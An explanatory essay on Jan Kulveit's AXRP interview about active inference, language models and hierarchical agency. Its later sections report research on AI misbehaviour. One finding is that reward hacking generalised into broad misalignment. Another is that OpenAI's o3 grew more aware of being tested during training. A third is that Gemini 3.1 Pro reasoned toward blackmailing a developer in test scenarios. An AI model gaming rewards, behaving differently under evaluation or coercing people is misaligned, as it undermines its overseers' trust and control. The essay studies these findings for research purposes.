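# Jan Kulveit's AXRP interview on active inference, language models and hierarchical agency

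## The interview and active inference: how prediction can drive action

*Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, released on 30 May 2024, is episode 32 of AXRP, a podcast on which Daniel Filan interviews artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers. Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Kulveit and Filan first discuss *Predictive Minds*, by Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023). *Predictive Minds* compares language models with the predicting minds described by active inference, a theory from neuroscience. They later discuss agents made of other agents, which Kulveit thinks existing mathematics doesn't describe adequately, and the worry that institutions may stop serving people once institutions no longer need people.

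Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group after he left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In its 2022 founding announcement, the group used the term "alignment interface" for the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a user and a chatbot or a laboratory and a government. Most alignment research focuses on a single interface. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI with its makers and rely on that AI to handle everything else, including politics. The group puts substantial probability on the problems at different interfaces interacting strongly. For instance, an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics even if it served its owner faithfully. Kulveit also told Filan that he expects something closer to an ecosystem of humans, AIs and mixtures of the two than a single system so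 far ahead that it settles all the other questions. One commenter on the announcement objected that the interface between developers and a single AI is hugely harder and more lethal than every other, in which case the usual narrow focus is right.

Kulveit defines an agent as a system that can be described briefly and efficiently in what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three stances that an observer can take towards a system. In the physical stance, the observer predicts the system from its matter and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer relies on what the system is for, and can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without opening the case. In the intentional stance, the observer ascribes beliefs and goals to the system and predicts that it will act on them. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words,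 while a physical description of the same cat would be very long. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and the definition isn't limited to animals and doesn't depend on any claim about consciousness.

Developers first pre-train a language model by adjusting a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then fine-tune it with a smaller round of training that shapes how it behaves, for example by making it answer as a helpful assistant would.

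### Perception as prediction

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a generative model, an internal model of the world that predicts what the senses are about to register. For decades before this, cognitive science mostly pictured perception as a one-way process in which light strikes the receptors in the eye, a dense stream of signals passes inwards, and each layer of the brain extracts something more abstract, from edges to shapes to objects. Kulveit gives the example of looking at his laptop screen. On the predictive theory, his brain predicts how strongly each photoreceptor will respond, and mainly passes inwards the prediction error, the difference between the predicted signal and the actual one, so it doesn't have to process every frame from scratch.

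*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) traces the idea to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who treated perception as unconscious inference, and then to the mathematician David Mumford, who proposed a wiring scheme for it. In Mumford's scheme, a higher brain area sends a lower area a template of the input it predicts there, and the lower area sends back whatever the template failed to predict. Karl Friston is the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference, so this is a proponent's history. The paper also gives a good example of what the generative model contributes. Viewers of a painting by Arcimboldo see a bowl of vegetables in one presentation and a face in the other, although the paint contains no face and the viewer supplies it.

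### From a predicted cup of tea to a moving hand

Active inference extends this mechanism to action. Suppose a person's brain predicts that their hand will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. The hand is empty now, so there is a prediction error. A system that could only perceive would have to give up the prediction, but a person can also make it true by picking up the cup.

Kulveit describes the steps as a kind of conditional reasoning, in which the brain takes the future state (hand holding cup) as given and infers the muscle positions most likely to go with it. The first answer is coarse, something like an extended arm and closed fingers. Lower layers fill in the detail, down to how far particular fibres should stretch. These details are also predictions about sensation, because the brain receives signals about the state of the muscles. When the signals differ from the predictions,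 the muscles move until the two match. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes the agent as if it were looking back from the end of its possible futures to infer which actions had led along the path it preferred. The theory calls action a form of inference because the agent infers its actions from the outcome in this way.

The quantity that active inference says a system minimises is free energy. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) gives the standard formula:

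F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation received through the senses, and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The generative model, p, assigns probabilities to states and observations. So p(s|o) is the exact probability of a state given the observation, under the model, and p(o) is the probability of the observation itself. The system's working belief about the state is q(s). KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(s) departs from p(s|o), and is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the observation's probability, which is larger for less likely observations.

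Since KL can never be negative, F can never be smaller than the surprisal, and this is what people mean when they call free energy an upper bound on surprise. The bound is useful because exact answers are usually too expensive to compute, while F has an equivalent form that needs only q and the joint probabilities of states and observations. The formula also separates the two things a system can do. Changing q shrinks the first term, and that is perception. But q does not appear in the second term, so no amount of rethinking makes the present observation less surprising under a given model. To lower that term the system has to act and bring about a more probable observation. (It can also learn, which means changing p itself.)

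A small calculation shows when a system can revise its belief and when it has to act. Suppose the system expects a body temperature of 37 °C, a sensor with a variance of 1 reads 36, and all beliefs are Gaussian (bell-shaped). Bayes' rule then averages the two numbers, weighting each by one divided by its variance. If the expectation is vague, with a variance of 100, the estimate is (0.37 + 36) / 1.01, or about 36.01, which is close to the sensor reading. If the expectation has a variance of 0.01, the estimate is (3700 + 36) / 101, or about 36.99. The belief hardly moves in this case, and only warming the body can remove the remaining error of nearly one degree between the estimate and the sensor reading.

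Free energy shows the same contrast. If q is the exact answer, F equals the surprisal, and warming the body until the sensor reads 37 lowers F by 1 / (2 × (prior variance + 1)). That is about 0.005 for the vague expectation and about 0.495 for the firm one, a hundred times as much. The equations are the same in both cases, and the prior variance determines whether the mismatch leads to a revised estimate of the body's temperature or to shivering.

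### Fixed priors and learned goals

The account so far doesn't explain why reducing prediction error would lead an animal to seek warmth, food or anything else that keeps it alive. Kulveit concedes this. He says an active inference system left to itself would explore a little to find out where its inputs come from, and beyond that would try to make its surroundings more predictable. Critics call the extreme case the dark-room problem. A creature that only reduces prediction error should stay in a dark, silent room until it starves.

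The standard solution is the fixed prior, a prediction that evidence cannot revise. Kulveit thinks the name is unfortunate, since a prior is ordinarily a starting belief that evidence does revise. In his account, evolution fixed the brain's expectation of certain bodily signals. When the body cools, the brain cannot learn to expect a cold body, so the error persists until behaviour removes it. Murray-Smith and colleagues note that this leads to an odd use of words, in which a person with a body temperature of 35 °C is "surprised", meaning that the temperature is both unexpected and undesirable. Fixed priors also give an agent a reason to leave the dark room, because a starving body sends signals that conflict with them.

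Kulveit offers a guess about how genes could install such expectations in a brain that has not yet learned anything about the world. Long before large brains existed, simple animals regulated themselves through chemicals in the blood and old neural circuits. Evolution then only needed to connect the newer predicting network to this older control system at a few important variables. DNA has too little room to specify a career, but it may have enough to specify food, mating, bodily integrity and perhaps social status.

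Everything more specific than the fixed priors is learned. Someone who grows up in a cool climate learns that people, themselves included, wear a jacket outdoors at 10 °C. The belief "I will be wearing a jacket outside" then leads to the prediction that their hand will pick up the jacket on the way to the door, and the hand does so. In this way, the learned belief works as a goal. Filan asked why people differ so much if they all share the same few fixed priors, and Kulveit answered that they have very different training data. A child in an unstable or violent home learns different expectations about risk, and language and culture add more things to predict and want.

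The jacket example leaves a gap that the theory can fill. An ordinary learned belief should weaken when it fails, so a person who forgot their jacket ten times in a row should conclude that they are someone who doesn't wear one. Presumably, the cold body prevents this by continuing to produce an error that no change in beliefs about jackets can remove. If so, the learned goal lasts only as long as a fixed prior supports it. Kulveit says the coupling to the fixed prior is needed "just for bootstrapping", which suggests he thinks learned goals can later persist more or less on their own, but the interview does not explain how.

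### Filan's objection: which way should the fit go?

Filan found the union of perception and action the most interesting and most doubtful claim in the theory. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, meaning that a person should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but acts to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Reducing both to the removal of prediction error seems to lose this distinction.

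He imagined a person about to pick up a cup, with a photograph of their own hand holding the cup lying next to it. If the aim is only to make vision match the prediction "I see my hand holding the cup", the person could look at the photograph, which takes less effort than reaching. But the eyes are supposed to show what is there while the hand picks up the cup, so presumably the brain must treat the two organs differently.

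Kulveit first answered that such convincing fakes are rare, and that a still photograph would not fit the rest of a person's world model. He cited the rubber hand experiments, in which the experimenter hides a participant's real hand, places a rubber one in view, and touches both at the same time. Because sight and touch agree, participants begin to feel that the rubber hand is their own, and Kulveit said some feel a little pain when somebody attacks it with a knife. He added that people might fall for perfect illusions more often if they were easy to make. The experiments are decent evidence that the brain uses agreement between the senses to infer which body parts belong to it. They do not show that the same process moves the arm. Filan raised this objection, saying that a person who sees the knife coming sends signals to the muscles and does not solve the problem by looking at some other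 hand.

Filan then suggested a possible solution, that the brain sends predictions to both organs, but the eye returns an error while the muscle carries the prediction out. Kulveit agreed that there is a real difference and said it lies at the boundary of the body, in how muscles differ from photoreceptors. He asked Filan to imagine muscles that cannot contract, so that somebody else has to move the arm and the muscles only report their state, as any sense organ does. If the muscles regain a little power, one that is contracted to 0.6 and receives the prediction that it should be at 0.75 can close the gap. Perception can gradually become action in this way, while most of the machinery deeper in the brain could stay the same.

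Anatomy gives this some support. In Friston and Parr's account of spinal reflexes, stretch receptors signal a muscle's length, and the reflex adjusts the muscle until the signal matches the brain's prediction. In one of their simulations, a model arm whose only motor commands are such predictions produces something like handwriting.

But the reply answers only part of the objection, because it explains how a prediction can move a limb but not why the brain keeps one prediction and abandons another. For simple regulation, the answer is the variance in the temperature example. For planning, the theory adds more structure. Friston and Parr separate systems whose predictions are fulfilled by reflexes from systems that model the consequences of their own actions and choose between possible futures. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) sets out the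 mathematics for the second kind. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and part of that score compares two probability distributions. One is what the agent believes will happen under the plan, which experience revises. The other, called the preference distribution, is what should happen, and it stays fixed. Proponents call both distributions beliefs, but only because "belief" is here a purely technical term for a probability distribution, as one defender puts it in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. So the planning version of the theory keeps Filan's distinction between the two directions of fit under other names.

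Kulveit thinks the theory predicts that humans are prone to wishful thinking by design, because if one mechanism handles both expecting and wanting, each should influence the other. Someone hoping to meet a friend will more easily see the friend's face in a stranger's. Kulveit suspects that this explains a good part of the known human biases. In the temperature example, the system with the firm expectation similarly estimates 36.99 while its sensor reads 36, which helps it regulate the temperature but makes its estimate less accurate. An agent that keeps its preferences in a separate distribution has much less reason to make this kind of error. How much wishful thinking to expect therefore depends on which version of the theory describes the brain. Kulveit offered the idea as an explanation of familiar biases and did not propose a test that could distinguish the versions.

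### How well the theory stands

Kulveit calls predictive processing "fairly non-controversial now in neuroscience circles", but says active inference has both strong proponents and people who reject it. He suspects that Friston's later ambition, to cover all living things and ground the theory in physics, may be overextended, though he sympathises with the wish for a physics of agency. He considers the mathematics unfinished and compares it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists could not yet tell which formulations were equivalent. He does not take the messy state of the mathematics as strong evidence that the theory is wrong.

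His first grade now looks generous. In *Predictive coding*, Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) review experiments that separate prediction error from fatigue in neurons. An animal repeatedly hears the pattern AAAB, then unexpectedly hears AAAA. Tired neurons should respond weakly to the last tone because it is a repetition, but neurons that signal prediction error should respond strongly because it breaks the expected pattern. Researchers using brain imaging and electrical field recordings had found such error responses across much of the cortex, including early sensory areas. When researchers recorded the firing of neurons in monkeys, they did not find these responses in the early and middle stages of hearing and vision. They found them mainly in the prefrontal cortex, and there in only about 2 per cent of neurons in one study and 9 per cent in another. Friston and Parr, however, write that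 experiments on single neurons are now confirming that neurons encode prediction errors. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review of the work on sensory cortex, lists agreements and conflicts and proposes new experiments in mice and primates to resolve the conflicts. Gabhart and colleagues accept that the brain predicts, but they dispute the more specific claim, which Kulveit also made, that the signal travelling inwards from the senses is basically just the error.

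No experiment could refute the free energy principle, the most general part of the theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it mathematics, no more open to refutation than calculus, and says that only the particular models people build with it can be tested. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He rejects the principle but has no objection to the hypothesis that parts of the mammalian brain perform approximate Bayesian inference, which might be true or false.

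Filan also asked why anyone should prefer this frame to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Kulveit did not claim a decisive advantage. He said reinforcement learning is so general that one can read the equations of active inference as a version of it with extra terms for gathering information. He prefers active inference partly for aesthetic reasons, and partly because pre-training a language model involves no reward and is awkward to describe in terms of one.

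In practice the two are even more alike. Torresan and colleagues point out that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they ought to do, so a designer has to write the preference distribution in advance. Researchers who run such agents on reinforcement learning tasks commonly define the reward as the observation the agent expects. Choosing the preferences matters as much as choosing a reward. In a maze of nine squares, ten agents with a firm preference for a particular square at each step all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents that had only the final goal made more mistakes but discovered all six routes to it. A designer who fixes the priors therefore still faces the familiar problem of specifying exactly what the system should aim for.

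*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites studies in which active inference often matched classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, while *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports doubts about whether it scales to complex problems as well as established methods do. Friston and Parr think the two theories differ in how well they explain an effect of Parkinson's drugs. Drugs that restore dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, ease the disease's slowed movement before the patient has had time to learn anything. They argue that this effect can be explained if dopamine sets the brain's confidence in its plans, but not if it is a signal for learning about reward.

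Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, finds cases like that one too rare. Samara, a psychologist at Leiden University, describes the evidence for active inference and its relatives as mixed and partly blames loose vocabulary. "Prediction" can refer to a sensation, a movement, an outcome or somebody's intention, and researchers can invoke precision, the weight a signal gets, after the fact to explain whichever result they obtained. Her main example is anxiety. On one account, anxious people hold threatening expectations about their bodies too firmly; on another, they give bodily signals too little weight. Both accounts fit predictive processing, and researchers who found only that anxious and calm people differ could claim support for either. She asks researchers to state beforehand what the brain is predicting, how they will measure the error, which kind of uncertainty is involved, how the error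 gets reduced, and what result would favour a rival explanation.

This complaint is more about the words than the equations, so Kulveit's comparison with early quantum mechanics does not answer it. His account of wishful thinking is open to the same complaint. Someone who mistakes a stranger in a crowd for a friend may expect too strongly to see the friend or trust their eyes too little, but an ordinary theory of motivated attention would predict the same mistake.

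## Language models as predictors that rarely see the effects of their actions

A pre-trained language model fits the perceiving half of active inference easily. Kulveit and colleagues treat the training text as sensory input. Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the prediction error on each token (a word or part of a word). Because people write about the world, a network that predicts their writing well ends up with a generative model of much of the world.

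They count a deployed model's outputs as actions because the outputs affect the world. People publish them on web pages, follow plans the model wrote, pass its text to other software and pick up ideas from it. In an earlier blog post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), Kulveit gives the example of a chatbot that finds an unusually good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those.

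Language models mostly lacked feedback from the effects of their outputs. Someone who moves a hand sees it move at once and learns from that. In 2023, companies trained a new base model (one that has only gone through pre-training) about once a year, and most effects of the previous model's outputs never reached the training text. So Kulveit and colleagues describe language models as active inference systems with a gap in the feedback loop.

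### Passive simulators and missing bodies

Many alignment researchers at the time thought of language models as simulators, a view the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. On this view, a network that learns to predict text learns to imitate whatever produces the text, including people with goals, without having those goals itself. Kulveit thinks a simulator is a generative model under another name, but he disagrees with the assumption that the model does not affect the world it predicts. He told Filan that people were starting to derive safety properties from this assumption, which he considers unstable. He expects a pure predictor to turn gradually into something that acts once its outputs influence its later inputs. A current descendant of the simulators view is the persona selection model, which Anthropic published in 2026. On that account, a model learns many characters from its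 training data and the context selects one of them.

In *Generating meaning* (2023), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues distinguished more sharply between organisms and generative AI. Organisms learn by acting to stay alive, and they constantly test their generative models by intervening in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues think this grounding is essential to real understanding, and that passive AI lacks it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the feedback loop between a model's actions and their observed effects tightens. A chatbot has no tangible body, but it does interact with the physical world through its users. That is a fair answer to the charge that language models cannot act, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, that an organism's actions decide whether it survives. Even a chatbot that knew all the effects of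 its answers would need some reason to prefer one effect to another.

### Hallucination as prediction without a vantage point

If human perception is a kind of hallucination that the senses keep correcting, a language model's false statements are easier to understand. Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine someone whose only sense is overhearing conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers, places and years. This person hears that a woman drew her sword and called for the death of heretics. It could be history, a fantasy novel or somebody playing a video game, and a good predictor has to allow for all three. Similarly, a model that states a falsehood may be continuing a text without being able to tell which world it describes. They suggest ordering training documents so that the context stays stable for longer.

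They also point out that a model's output becomes part of its input. If a model invents an expert, the name stays in the conversation alongside the user's text, and the model may treat it as something it was told. They compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that someone else is moving their body. But their statement that models do not distinguish outputs from inputs is now too strong, because in experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models could sometimes tell words they had intended from words an experimenter had put into their answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, showed the most introspective awareness overall.

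### Three routes back into training

Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close in three ways. In the loosest, a model's published outputs end up in the next model's training text because nobody filtered them out. This takes months or years, the outputs make up a small part of the text, and the next model may have entirely new weights. The loop is tighter when a company fine-tunes later versions of a model on its conversations with users, which also record how the users responded. It is tightest with continuous online learning, in which outputs and users' responses update the weights directly. With each step from loosest to tightest, feedback arrives sooner, makes up more of the training data, and reaches a model that shares more of its weights with the one that produced the outputs.

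They expected companies to tighten the loop because customers want models that adapt to new information and act independently. They knew that web search and training on rewards were already partial loops, but left them off the list because the model's actions after deployment did not feed back into its training. This exclusion matters because much of the evidence below comes from training on rewards.

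They predict that a closed loop will give models more agency, more self-awareness, and a drive to change the world to match their predictions. In his post, Kulveit calls it "borderline obvious" that model outputs act on the world, is moderately confident that the loop will close, and labels the consequences speculative. He adds that the world can move towards a model's predictions without the model wanting anything.

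### A loop that closes only during a conversation

Filan objected that the loop between action and perception is already closed, because each token a language model produces joins the text it then responds to. He asked why this doesn't count as acting and perceiving.

Kulveit agreed that it sort of is, but said that it resembles short-term memory that doesn't get stored. The token affects the rest of the conversation but doesn't change the weights. The deep abstractions come from pre-training, where the model only reads, and he guesses that a system has trouble learning a good sense of cause and effect later if its own actions weren't involved from the start. He also said that he wouldn't be surprised if models got better at understanding who they are over a long enough conversation. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because a model that runs a program, reads the error message and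 tries again sees the effects of its actions within minutes. It can use them without any change to its weights, so the remaining gap is in what it keeps for the next task.

### Whether anything works as a fixed prior

Filan said that pre-training seems to supply nothing like the fixed priors that lead an animal to seek food or warmth. Kulveit called this "basically correct". He suggested that later training fixes some of a model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say, and that predictions of specific words follow from these. Filan replied that one can remove the safety training from a very large model for under a hundred dollars, which would be surprising if that training had installed anything fundamental. Kulveit largely agreed, saying that human fixed priors shape learning from the start, while fine-tuning patches a finished predictor and is "way more shallow".

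Pre-training may supply more than either of them allowed. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios, such as whether to train its successor to share its own goals. Only some of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

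| Pre-training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. So text about AI can give a model expectations about its own conduct that later training does not remove. This is good evidence for the part of the loosest route in which text about AI shapes the next AI. It does not test the whole loop, because other models wrote the documents to order and nothing the trained models did came back to them. The harmful effect of text about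 badly behaved AI is also weaker than the benefit of text about well-behaved AI. After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

These expectations are not fixed priors either, since 1 per cent of the text was enough to shift them by 36 percentage points. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the good documents only in the last tenth of base training, so at least some things that a model learns late do go deep. (Kulveit's guess about late learning concerned cause and effect, which these scenarios don't measure.)

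*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models that had learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by cheating on the task, became misaligned more broadly. Standard alignment training made the models behave well on chat-like prompts but not when they worked as agents, which supports Filan's suspicion that such training is shallow. The broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers used pre-training-style documents to break the association between reward hacking and bad conduct. What the models learned from their own rewarded actions apparently depended on what they had read about such actions.

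### How a model finds out which system it is

Kulveit illustrates the link between action and self-awareness with a person whose only sensory input is the feed from hundreds of security cameras in a large building. The person can learn the building's layout and the habits of everyone in it and still not know which figure on the screens they are. The quickest way to find out is to wave a hand. Filan suggested looking for the desk with all the monitors instead. Kulveit agreed that this would help, as would knowing that one is wearing a blue coat, but he thinks such methods are slower and less reliable than waving.

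Kulveit reasoned that if a language model has read a lot about chatbots, its best guess about itself should be the chatbot that people write about most, and he noted that many models did call themselves ChatGPT. For *who do llms self identify as* (2026), a researcher asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, mostly ChatGPT or Claude, but the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers. The rate over all answers was about 8 per cent. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to unsettle a model's identity, models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

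Part of this may simply come from distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers and the model can pick up the other's name. When the Kimi K2 and K2.5 models from the Chinese company Moonshot gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95 per cent of the time. Their successor K3 reportedly also gave its name as Claude, and *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Moonshot had distilled millions of exchanges with Claude. Distillation is a weaker explanation for why Claude models, when asked in Chinese or Russian, gave their name as Qwen or DeepSeek, two Chinese models. That looks more like Kulveit's mechanism, with the language of the question changing which chatbot the model predicts. The models did not learn their names by acting in either case, and the errors support his remark that this way of locating oneself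 is unreliable.

A model that recognised its own writing might see some of the effects of its actions. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a given passage. They did about as well as chance, and only a few ever named themselves. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested between 13 and 21 models, depending on the experiment. The results varied a lot with whether the model saw one text or two, whether the text appeared in the user's turn or the model's own, and what kind of task had produced it. Models also tended to claim whichever text they judged to be better, so a strong writer can score well without recognising its own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study by Ackerman and colleagues in which a chat-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights recognised its own text, while its base model did poorly. That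 fits the idea that reading alone gives a model little self-knowledge, though chat tuning also makes a model better at answering questions of any kind.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The researchers added the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal state and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes in 42.3 per cent of trials with no injection and in roughly 40 per cent of trials with one, so it was not detecting the injections. The fine-tuned version detected a modest share of injections and gave no false alarms.

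They then examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. The ability appeared at the stage that used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When the researchers ran this training themselves on the model from the preceding stage, its detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained the model only to imitate the better answers, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate.

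Imitating an answer means predicting its tokens, so this result supports the view that prediction is not enough for this sort of self-knowledge. But it doesn't support the active inference explanation very well, because preference optimisation uses answer pairs prepared in advance, and the model neither acts nor sees the effects of its actions. The self-knowledge seems to come from the contrast between good and bad answers. Simpler self-knowledge doesn't require even this contrast. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then got better at saying what its first word would be when asked, although it hadn't been trained on that question. It may only have linked each question to a word, which is much less than having a model of itself as a cause.

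The best evidence for Kulveit's prediction comes from training a model on the results of its actions. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training had included no alignment tests. During training, the model acted, a scoring process judged the results, and the scores changed its weights. This feedback is much more direct than any the model could get through its outputs on web pages. However, the measure counts only awareness that the model puts into words, and the training may have changed how readily it does so.

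### Prediction error alone, or training on results

Kulveit makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that closing the loop produces agents. The o3 result is relevant to this claim, as is the general success of reward training in producing models that carry out long tasks. The second is that minimising prediction error is enough to produce agents, even if nobody is trying to build one. The o3 result cannot settle this second claim, because OpenAI chose the tasks and rewards to make a more capable system.

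A small calculation shows why the stronger claim needs its own evidence. Suppose 30 per cent of human explanations of a formula use method A and the rest use method B. A base model that has learned this will use A 30 per cent of the time. If it writes a fifth of the next training text, the share of A there is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3, which is still 0.3. On average, a faithful predictor that trains on its own outputs does not move the world in any direction. Now suppose fine-tuning has made the deployed model use A 90 per cent of the time. The share becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.42, and the next base model learns the new figure. In Kulveit's own example, the shift comes from users repeating an explanation they find helpful, so in both cases people's preferences determine its direction.

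A system that reduced prediction error by changing the world would instead always use B, because that lowers the share of A to 0.24 and makes the choice of method easier to predict. The lowest achievable average surprisal would fall from about 0.611 to 0.551. This is a mild version of the dark room. Ordinary pre-training does not optimize for it, because each update treats the text as fixed and does not reward the model for having influenced it. Kulveit's post proposes a subtler process, in which the next round of training selects computations that have already made the text fit them better. That could happen, because training tends to leave a computation mostly unchanged if it fits the text. But a tendency for successful computations to persist is much weaker than a drive to bring about particular outcomes.

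*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) still defends the stronger claim, without using rewards or utilities. It defines an action, roughly, as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is something the system expects to happen that depends on its actions. The main example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which behaved unethically in about a quarter of the test scenarios that it had recognised as artificial. In one case it reasoned that blackmailing a developer "perfectly fits the scenario". The post interprets this as the model completing the most coherent story, with no stable preference about being shut down.

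That is plausible, but a model that had learned from rewards to give the expected solutions to puzzles could behave the same way. The post also relies on fine-tuning to give models the firm expectations that make them resemble agents, so its explanation still depends on developers' choices. It offers no experiments and says that a full mathematical model is still missing. A direct test would train two models only on next-token prediction, feeding back to one the effects of its own outputs and to the other the effects of a different model's outputs. It would then check whether only the first learned to make its future text easier to predict.

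## Hierarchical agency: the search for a theory of agents made of agents

Active inference, as described so far, concerns one agent at a time. But many things that people describe as having beliefs and goals are made of parts that people describe the same way. A firm plans and competes, and so do its departments and the people in them. Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents, and he uses the term "hierarchical agency" when it is useful to model both levels as agents.

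Kulveit told Filan that he sometimes thinks of himself as made of parts. One wants to reduce the risks from advanced AI, another wants to drink good tea, and a third wants time with his partner. One part could seize control and suppress the rest, as in a dictatorship. He hopes instead that each part does better by belonging to him, as the members of a well-functioning family do. A whole can also lose too much agency to its parts and disintegrate. Filan suggested cancer as an example, and Kulveit agreed that in cancer one part violates the contract.

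### Why a cult is hard to model

In a cult, the superagent gains agency while its members lose some. Kulveit described meeting members of a religion he didn't name near an underground station. He thinks it makes sense to model them as slightly robotic humans who carry out a strategy that benefits the group. If asked, they would mostly approve of what they are doing.

The usual mathematics fails because of that approval. It describes an agent with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent wants it. Suppose a cult wants its members to recruit strangers all day, and a member has come to want the same. Their utility functions rank the outcomes identically, so by this measure the member and the cult are perfectly aligned, just like a family whose members all want to spend Sunday together.

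A theory needs something besides the two functions to tell these cases apart. The cult changed what its members want for its own benefit, but parents and schools also change what children want, so the history of those wants is a poor test on its own. Another possible test is how much the members can still do and want on their own. Kulveit mostly talks in these terms, saying that good arrangements make the agents at both levels more empowered, though he leaves open how to measure empowerment. Filan added that many people want to be useful to something larger than themselves, so a theory can't count all the agency that members give up to the group as a loss.

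### Three requirements, and game theory as the model

In a post from November 2024, written as an interview in which the language model Claude asks the questions, Jan Kulveit sets out what he wants from a mathematical theory of such systems:

- The objects at every level have the same type, which makes the theory scale-free. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
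- The theory can describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a superagent that gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- The objects represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels.

The sentence "the corporation wants its employees to be more loyal" is a good test of all three, because it requires a corporation that can want things, employees who are also agents, and a want about what those employees want.

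Kulveit takes game theory as his model for a successful theory of hierarchical agency. Before John von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others gave conflict and cooperation a mathematical form, knowledge of them was scattered across military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics, and he suspects that most people did not expect mathematics to help. Someone comparing those fields might still have noticed the same gap in each. He sees a similar gap today wherever a whole and its parts both act, for instance when training gives an AI several objectives that then interact and change. He most wants to be able to express ideas such as a superagent being kind to its subagents, or a fair way for values to evolve.

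The analogy with game theory explains what the theory would be good for, but it is weak evidence that the theory exists, since we remember game theory because it worked. One commenter on the post noted that economics, politics and psychology use mathematics for only parts of their subject. Kulveit answered that alignment needs specifications that hold up as systems become more intelligent. A developer can train a model to minimise a KL divergence, or can tell it in English to become less surprised by what it reads and have an AI judge the result. He expects heavy training on the second instruction to go wrong, because the model's representation of a word like "surprised" is probably not very stable. He thinks current training on words like "honesty" works mainly because it is shallow compared with pre-training. This is a good reason to want a formula for kindness, though there may not be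 one.

### What the existing theories can express

Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. However, it normally represents a coalition as a set of players and the total payoff they can secure together. A modeller can add a corporation as another player that pays employees for loyal behaviour, but this player is then separate from the employees rather than made up of them. Standard games also treat players' preferences as fixed, so they can represent a corporation paying for obedience but not one that wants its employees to have different preferences.

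**Social choice theory**, the study of how votes and preferences combine, covers only the upward direction, from the employees' preferences to a decision. Kulveit complains that it offers no easy way to describe what the corporation wants from its staff.

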